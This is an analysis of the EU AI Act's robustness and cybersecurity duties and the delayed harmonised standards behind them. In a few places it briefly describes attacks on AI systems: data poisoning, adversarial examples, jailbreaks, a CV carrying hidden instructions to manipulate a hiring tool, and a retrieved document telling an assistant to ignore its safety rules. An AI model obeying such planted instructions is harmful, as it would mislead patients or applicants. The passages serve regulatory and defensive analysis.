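The Act uses "data poisoning" for attacks on the "training data set". The draft also includes attacks on data that a system uses during operation, such as documents it retrieves to answer a question. If someone falsifies a dosage table that a hospital's AI assistant looks up, the patient gets the wrong dose even though the model's training is unaffected. The draft is right to include this case, which the Act covers only through its general duty of resilience.

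The draft's definition of adversarial examples is narrower than the Act's because it requires a "small perturbation" compared with a typical input, while the Act covers any input designed to make the model err. A sticker that hides half a road sign is hardly a small change, but the Act covers it. The draft defines model evasion separately and without a size limit, so that definition may cover large changes. If it does not, a provider that tests only small changes would have no presumption of conformity for large ones, because a standard cannot narrow the law. The draft's definition of adversarial examples is also wider than the Act's in one respect, since it does not require that anyone designed the input to mislead.

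The draft also defines prompt injection, which the Act never mentions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the system instructions that conflict with its intended use. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in material that the system will process later, such as a web page. Indirect prompt injection closely resembles data poisoning. A false dosage in a retrieved document is poisoned data, while an instruction in the same document for the assistant to ignore its safety rules is an indirect prompt injection. The provider needs different defences against the two attacks, because checking the facts in a document will not reveal a hidden command.

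### Who is an "unauthorised third party"?

An applicant who hides instructions in a CV is allowed to use the upload page. If "unauthorised" means having no right to use the system, Article 15(5) covers intruders but not this applicant. If it means having no permission for the particular act, the article also covers the applicant, since no employer allows candidates to manipulate the ranking.

The second reading is more convincing. Article 15 lists adversarial examples, which usually arrive through the normal input channel, often from people entitled to use it. Listing them would achieve little if only intruders counted as attackers. Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties", a phrase about intent rather than access rights, and CEN/CENELEC use the same words in their definition of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues likewise place jailbreaks, which get a language model to bypass its safety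 limits, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

The word "third" is a harder obstacle to covering insiders. A recruiter who manipulates the tool to help a friend works for the deployer, and an engineer who poisons the training data may work for the provider, so neither is clearly a third party. Article 9 still requires the provider to assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the provider could not simply ignore the recruiter. The draft's definition of direct prompt injection refers only to "an attacker", so a provider that follows it has no reason to exclude insiders.

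### When the Cyber Resilience Act is enough

Many high-risk AI systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. In *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation by the Commission's AI Office, Jugel says that the Cyber Resilience Act sets general rules for digital products and the AI Act adds rules specific to AI.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions. The system must meet that Act's essential security requirements, such as access control, encryption and security updates. The manufacturer must have proper processes for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

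Because of the last condition, meeting the basic requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act is not always enough to fulfil Article 15's cybersecurity requirement. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) concludes otherwise in its example of recruiting software on a cloud platform. The basic requirements do not mention poisoned data or adversarial examples, but a recital says that the manufacturer's risk assessment should take both into account. A provider that encrypts its data and installs every update, but has never considered poisoning, could not truthfully declare that it had reached the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

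The essential requirement that products reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", where the risk assessment makes it applicable, could also be difficult for AI to meet. Researchers can construct adversarial examples for most image models, so a very literal reading would keep much AI off the market. Authorities will probably have to distinguish between a specific weakness that the provider could fix and the general susceptibility of such models to adversarial examples.

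Not every provider can use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which rules out the X-ray software. A bank that builds a credit scorer solely for its own use can't use the route either, because it has not placed a product on the market. Even Taylor Wessing's example may not qualify, because the law covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, and a tool that runs entirely on the provider's servers may not involve such a product.

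The arrangement does not cover accuracy and robustness because they are not tested under the Cyber Resilience Act. A credit-scoring system can be secure against hackers and still reject reliable borrowers because of a feedback loop. Its provider must separately show compliance with the accuracy and robustness requirements of Article 15.

Providers normally follow the AI Act's conformity assessment for both laws, so the maker of the recruiting software could assess its own security. There is an exception for certain "important" and "critical" products, categories that include smart door locks, firewalls and smartcards. If the AI Act would let the provider assess such a product itself, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures apply to the security part, so a firewall with AI still needs an outside check.

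In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council repeated the rule in the AI Act, as Article 42(3). According to a recital of the Digital Omnibus, also on EUR-Lex, they wanted to make the link more visible without changing how the two laws interact. The new paragraph has applied since 2 August 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records. The route it refers to cannot be used yet, because Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies only from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. Article 15 begins to apply to Annex III systems nine days earlier, and it is doubtful whether a provider could rely on the route for a system launched between those two dates.

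### Cybersecurity certificates

A provider can also obtain a voluntary certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certified system is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the certificate covers them. A certificate that covers only secure login and encrypted storage would therefore create no presumption that the system is protected against poisoned training data.

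The two laws also use the word "cybersecurity" differently. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Cybersecurity Act covers accidental as well as deliberate threats, while the AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness. A cybersecurity certificate might therefore confirm that a system survives a power cut, but it would create no presumption of robustness, because recital 122 of the AI Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, leaves the accuracy and robustness requirements unaffected.

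## Who decides how to measure and what level is enough?

The provider chooses the metrics and sets the scores it considers acceptable, but an authority may later disagree. The Act relies on benchmarks and harmonised standards to make these choices less arbitrary, but no harmonised standard on accuracy or robustness exists yet.

### What the Commission must do about benchmarks

National institutes of metrology, the science of measurement, keep the references that others use to calibrate their instruments, so that a kilogram is the same in Lisbon and Helsinki. Recital 74 of the Act links the Commission's task of encouraging AI benchmarks to this tradition and to the EU's laws on weighing and measuring instruments. Under the recital, the Commission should also collaborate with international partners working on the same problem.

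The Commission only has to encourage this work. It could fund a test data set, bring laboratories together or publish a method, but it does not have to do any of these in particular.

An AI benchmark is usually a set of test cases with known answers and a rule for scoring them. It is harder to share than a reference weight, which can calibrate every shop scale. Chest X-rays from Shenzhen are a poor reference for software that a hospital in Madrid will use, and useless for a hiring tool. Once the test cases are public, developers can also train on them and raise their scores without any improvement in real use. Tamponi and colleagues warn that a benchmark can become obsolete within months.

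Researchers have already built several benchmarks, including RobustBench, which compares models under adversarial attack, and WILDS, which tests them on data from unfamiliar sources. These benchmarks can rank models, but they do not set the score a system needs before a provider can sell it. The Act also does not specify which benchmarks are appropriate or who should maintain them.

Metrology bodies outside the EU institutions also work on AI. NIST, the US national measurement institute, runs a programme that develops metrics for robustness and performance in language, vision and robotics. *International Standards on AI*, from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), is a guide to existing documents. It helps a provider find a method but does not supply a new one.

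Article 15(2) does not mention cybersecurity, so a strict reading would exclude RobustBench, which tests deliberate attacks. But the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics" could cover it, and it would be odd for the Commission to leave out one of the few areas where researchers already share a test.

### The requests for standards and their deadlines

The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. It adopted a new request in mid-2025 with a deadline of August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's presentation *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The Commission lists ten areas for standards, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

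A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the standards. Its members come from companies, universities, public bodies and civil society. Commission officials observe the meetings but do not draft. The Commission still has considerable power over the result, because a standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission accepts it. The Commission now also checks each draft standard it has requested before it goes out for public comment, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

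The committee missed the first deadline for every standard and the second for most of them. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. The drafters made the same complaint, and StandICT.eu's undated appeal, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, says they are "urgently looking for experts" on those two subjects. Many of the experts who did join had never written a standard. Bertuzzi's *We can't 'timebox' EU's AI standard setting, expert warns* (2025) reports that Adam Leon Smith, one of the experts leading the work, blamed the delays mainly on its complexity, such as the need to reconcile fundamental rights with international standards. He called it an "oversimplification" to accuse large technology companies of deliberately stalling.

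In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, on which the working groups would then give final comments. They also shortened the approval procedure. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, and then a formal vote on the revised text. Under the new rule a positive vote in the enquiry is enough, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version.

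Because of the shortcut, the first edition may appear with a known gap, even if a hospital association points out during the enquiry that a robustness test misses a common scanner fault. If the Commission accepts that edition, providers could then rely on it until the next one replaces it.

The measures added to a dispute about who gets to take part. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Outsiders also find the process hard to follow because the committee's working drafts are confidential. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, but the ruling does not make the drafting process public. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about the EU institutions, asked the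 Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What happened to accuracy and robustness

The committee planned one "trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229, for five of the ten areas, but then split the draft in two. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. In December 2025 the committee expected Part 2 to enter public enquiry on 11 February 2026. ETUC reported in its February 2026 newsletter that the working group went through the last objections at the end of January and that its final draft was due to go to the Commission in February.

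That enquiry did not take place as planned. The Serbian standards institute records a new Part 3, for transparency and human oversight, approved on 11 March (ISS, 2026), which suggests that the committee was already dividing the text again. In July, Luxembourg's standards portal listed logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with no part for accuracy or robustness (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). On 4 August the German standards body registered two new projects, Part 4 for accuracy (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*) and Part 5 for robustness.

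| Draft | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German draft edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry, 7 August to 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |
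| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | German enquiry, 15 May to 15 July 2026 |

DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the description is about transparency, so the listing could mislead buyers.

The project records contain no reason for the split. The Commission may have found the accuracy and robustness text inadequate, as it had found an early cybersecurity draft in late 2025. Or the committee may have separated the subjects so that the easier ones could go ahead. These explanations are plausible and compatible, and both fit the order in which the parts reached enquiry.

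The records for Parts 4 and 5 give no target date either, but the standard on quality management offers a rough comparison. Its enquiry closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, and the Luxembourg list shows it as published by July. If the accuracy standard also took six months from the close of its enquiry to publication, the enquiry would have to close by early June 2027 for the standard to appear before the duties start on 2 December 2027. The Commission would still have to review the standard before citing it. The drafters can build on the old Part 2, but a provider of an Annex III system would be unwise to plan on a presumption of conformity for accuracy or robustness from the first day. In October 2026 CEN and CENELEC published a report on the committee's latest plenary under the headline "Final stretch before the publication of harmonized standards", but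 that is unlikely to describe two projects registered in August.

The cybersecurity standard is further along. The Commission sent back the early draft, the working group rewrote it, and in May 2026 CEN/CENELEC had the new version, prEN 18282, out for enquiry. Judging by the quality management standard, a negative vote would not necessarily delay it for long. A provider may therefore have a recognised method for dealing with attacks on its system well before it has one for ordinary errors.

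### What the supporting standards offer

JTC 21 can also draw on more technical documents, many of them from the international bodies ISO and IEC. The main one for robustness is the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*.

Part 1 of the series, which CEN and CENELEC adopted as a technical report in December 2023, gives an overview of three types of methods. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops on a sample of altered inputs. Formal methods prove that no change within a defined limit can alter the result, for example that brightening an X-ray by up to 2% never turns "disease" into "no disease". Such a proof is stronger evidence than any sample, but it depends on restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Part 2 covers formal methods, and Part 3, which was in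 its final ballot until April 2026, covers statistical ones.

The series covers only neural networks, so it is of limited use to a bank whose credit scorer consists of decision trees. The overview in Part 1 contains only guidance, and *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that such a document cannot create a presumption of conformity.

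The committees are preparing separate accuracy documents for different types of system. ISO/IEC 23282 sets out how to evaluate systems that process language, with requirements for applying each metric, and prEN 18281 does the same for systems that process images. The X-ray software could use the image standard, and a tool that reads CVs could use the language one. The closest match for the credit scorer is ISO/IEC 4213, which covers measuring performance in tasks such as classification and recommendation. All three were still under development in July 2026. They cover how to measure a result, so a provider that follows them correctly may still not know whether the result is good enough.

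### How detailed should the standards be?

The JRC argues for general standards, with additions for particular sectors or types of system where necessary. It thinks no standard can prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, so standards should mainly require each provider to show that its own metrics and thresholds are appropriate. One set of rules then covers every sector, including uses nobody has thought of yet, and providers can adopt better methods as research advances. The JRC also wants precise requirements, and warns that a large number of abstract ones would be "highly counterproductive".

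Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be both general and precise enough to apply to a specific case. A provider that picks its own disturbances, metrics and tolerated loss can design a test it is sure to pass. They also think the planned robustness standards don't meet the Commission's request, which calls for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them, and for specifications by domain where relevant.

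They propose keeping the general standards for shared principles and terms, and adding sector standards that list the disturbances a system is likely to meet, their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would also run a repository of tests, metrics and benchmarks, where providers could propose new methods and report their experience. The entries would be informative only, so they could change quickly without a vote but would create no presumption of conformity.

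Medical imaging shows why the proposal is attractive. Suppose one maker of X-ray software tests it on blurred images and loses one point of recall. A competitor tests on images from three hospitals that supplied no training data and loses six. Both might comply with a general standard if they justified their choice of test, and a hospital could easily buy the first product because its figure looks better. A sector standard could require both makers to test on images from other hospitals and scanners, which would make the figures comparable. Experts could probably agree on such a test, because doctors can often confirm a disease by other means, such as a biopsy.

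But a single standard for medical imaging may also be too general. The kidney and tuberculosis studies that Tamponi and colleagues compare both involve networks that detect disease in images, yet these networks need very different tests. Separate standards for each kind of image would require even more experts, and JTC 21 has struggled to find enough for the general standards. A repository could handle this variety better, though companies have little reason to publish the tests their own products failed.

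The correct answer is much less clear for a hiring tool. Suppose the tool agrees with past recruiters on 900 of 1,000 CVs. Its provider could declare 90% accuracy, even if the recruiters wrongly marked down applicants with career breaks and the tool learned to do the same. The provider could instead check how well the recommended people later did their jobs. But if the employer hired only 50 of the 1,000, it doesn't know how the other 950 would have performed. A general standard would leave this choice to the provider. A sector standard could at least require providers to state what they measured accuracy against, but it could hardly impose the same measure for every job, since a call centre can judge new staff within weeks and a research laboratory may need years.

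Robustness is easier to standardise here. A sector standard could list changes that should not affect an applicant's chances, such as a new CV layout or a synonym for a job title. Suppose the tool shortlists 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 12 of them drop off the list when only the layout of their CVs changes. A standard can require every provider to run this test and report the result. Whether 12 is too many depends on how much arbitrary treatment applicants should have to accept, which is not something that expertise in machine learning can settle.

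Sector standards are therefore more promising for choosing tests than for setting pass marks. A general standard could remove much of the arbitrariness by setting minimum evidence requirements, which Tamponi and colleagues also want. It could require providers to set the tolerated loss before testing, use some data from outside their own development and list the foreseeable conditions they did not test. These rules would work for both the X-ray software and the hiring tool.

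### What providers can use in the meantime

AESIA's practical guides, such as the one with the robustness test for false complaints, are useful for planning tests and documentation. But following them creates no presumption of conformity, so an authority in another country could judge the same evidence differently.

On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk (European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026)). They help providers determine whether Article 15 applies to them, but not how to comply with it. The Commission plans further guidelines on the obligations themselves, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

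A provider can also work from the draft standards, such as prEN 18282, which DIN sells in English from €149.80. Following it would be reasonable evidence of current good practice, although the final version may differ. ISO/IEC 42001, a published standard for managing AI within an organisation, is easier to get certified against but less relevant. The European Commission considers that the standard's aims and definitions do not match the Act's rules on quality management, and a certificate under it does not show that a particular system is accurate or robust.

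If the standards take too long, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications. One ground for doing so is that the standards bodies missed the deadline in the Commission's request. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal or likely to be cited within a reasonable period. The August 2026 deadline for accuracy and robustness has passed, so the argument would be about what period is reasonable. The Commission could make a good case for acting if Parts 4 and 5 have not reached enquiry by mid-2027.

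A provider that did not follow the common specifications would have to show that its own solution was at least equivalent, which makes the specifications harder to ignore than a standard. But the Commission would need the same scarce experts to write them, and would itself have to decide how much detail to prescribe.
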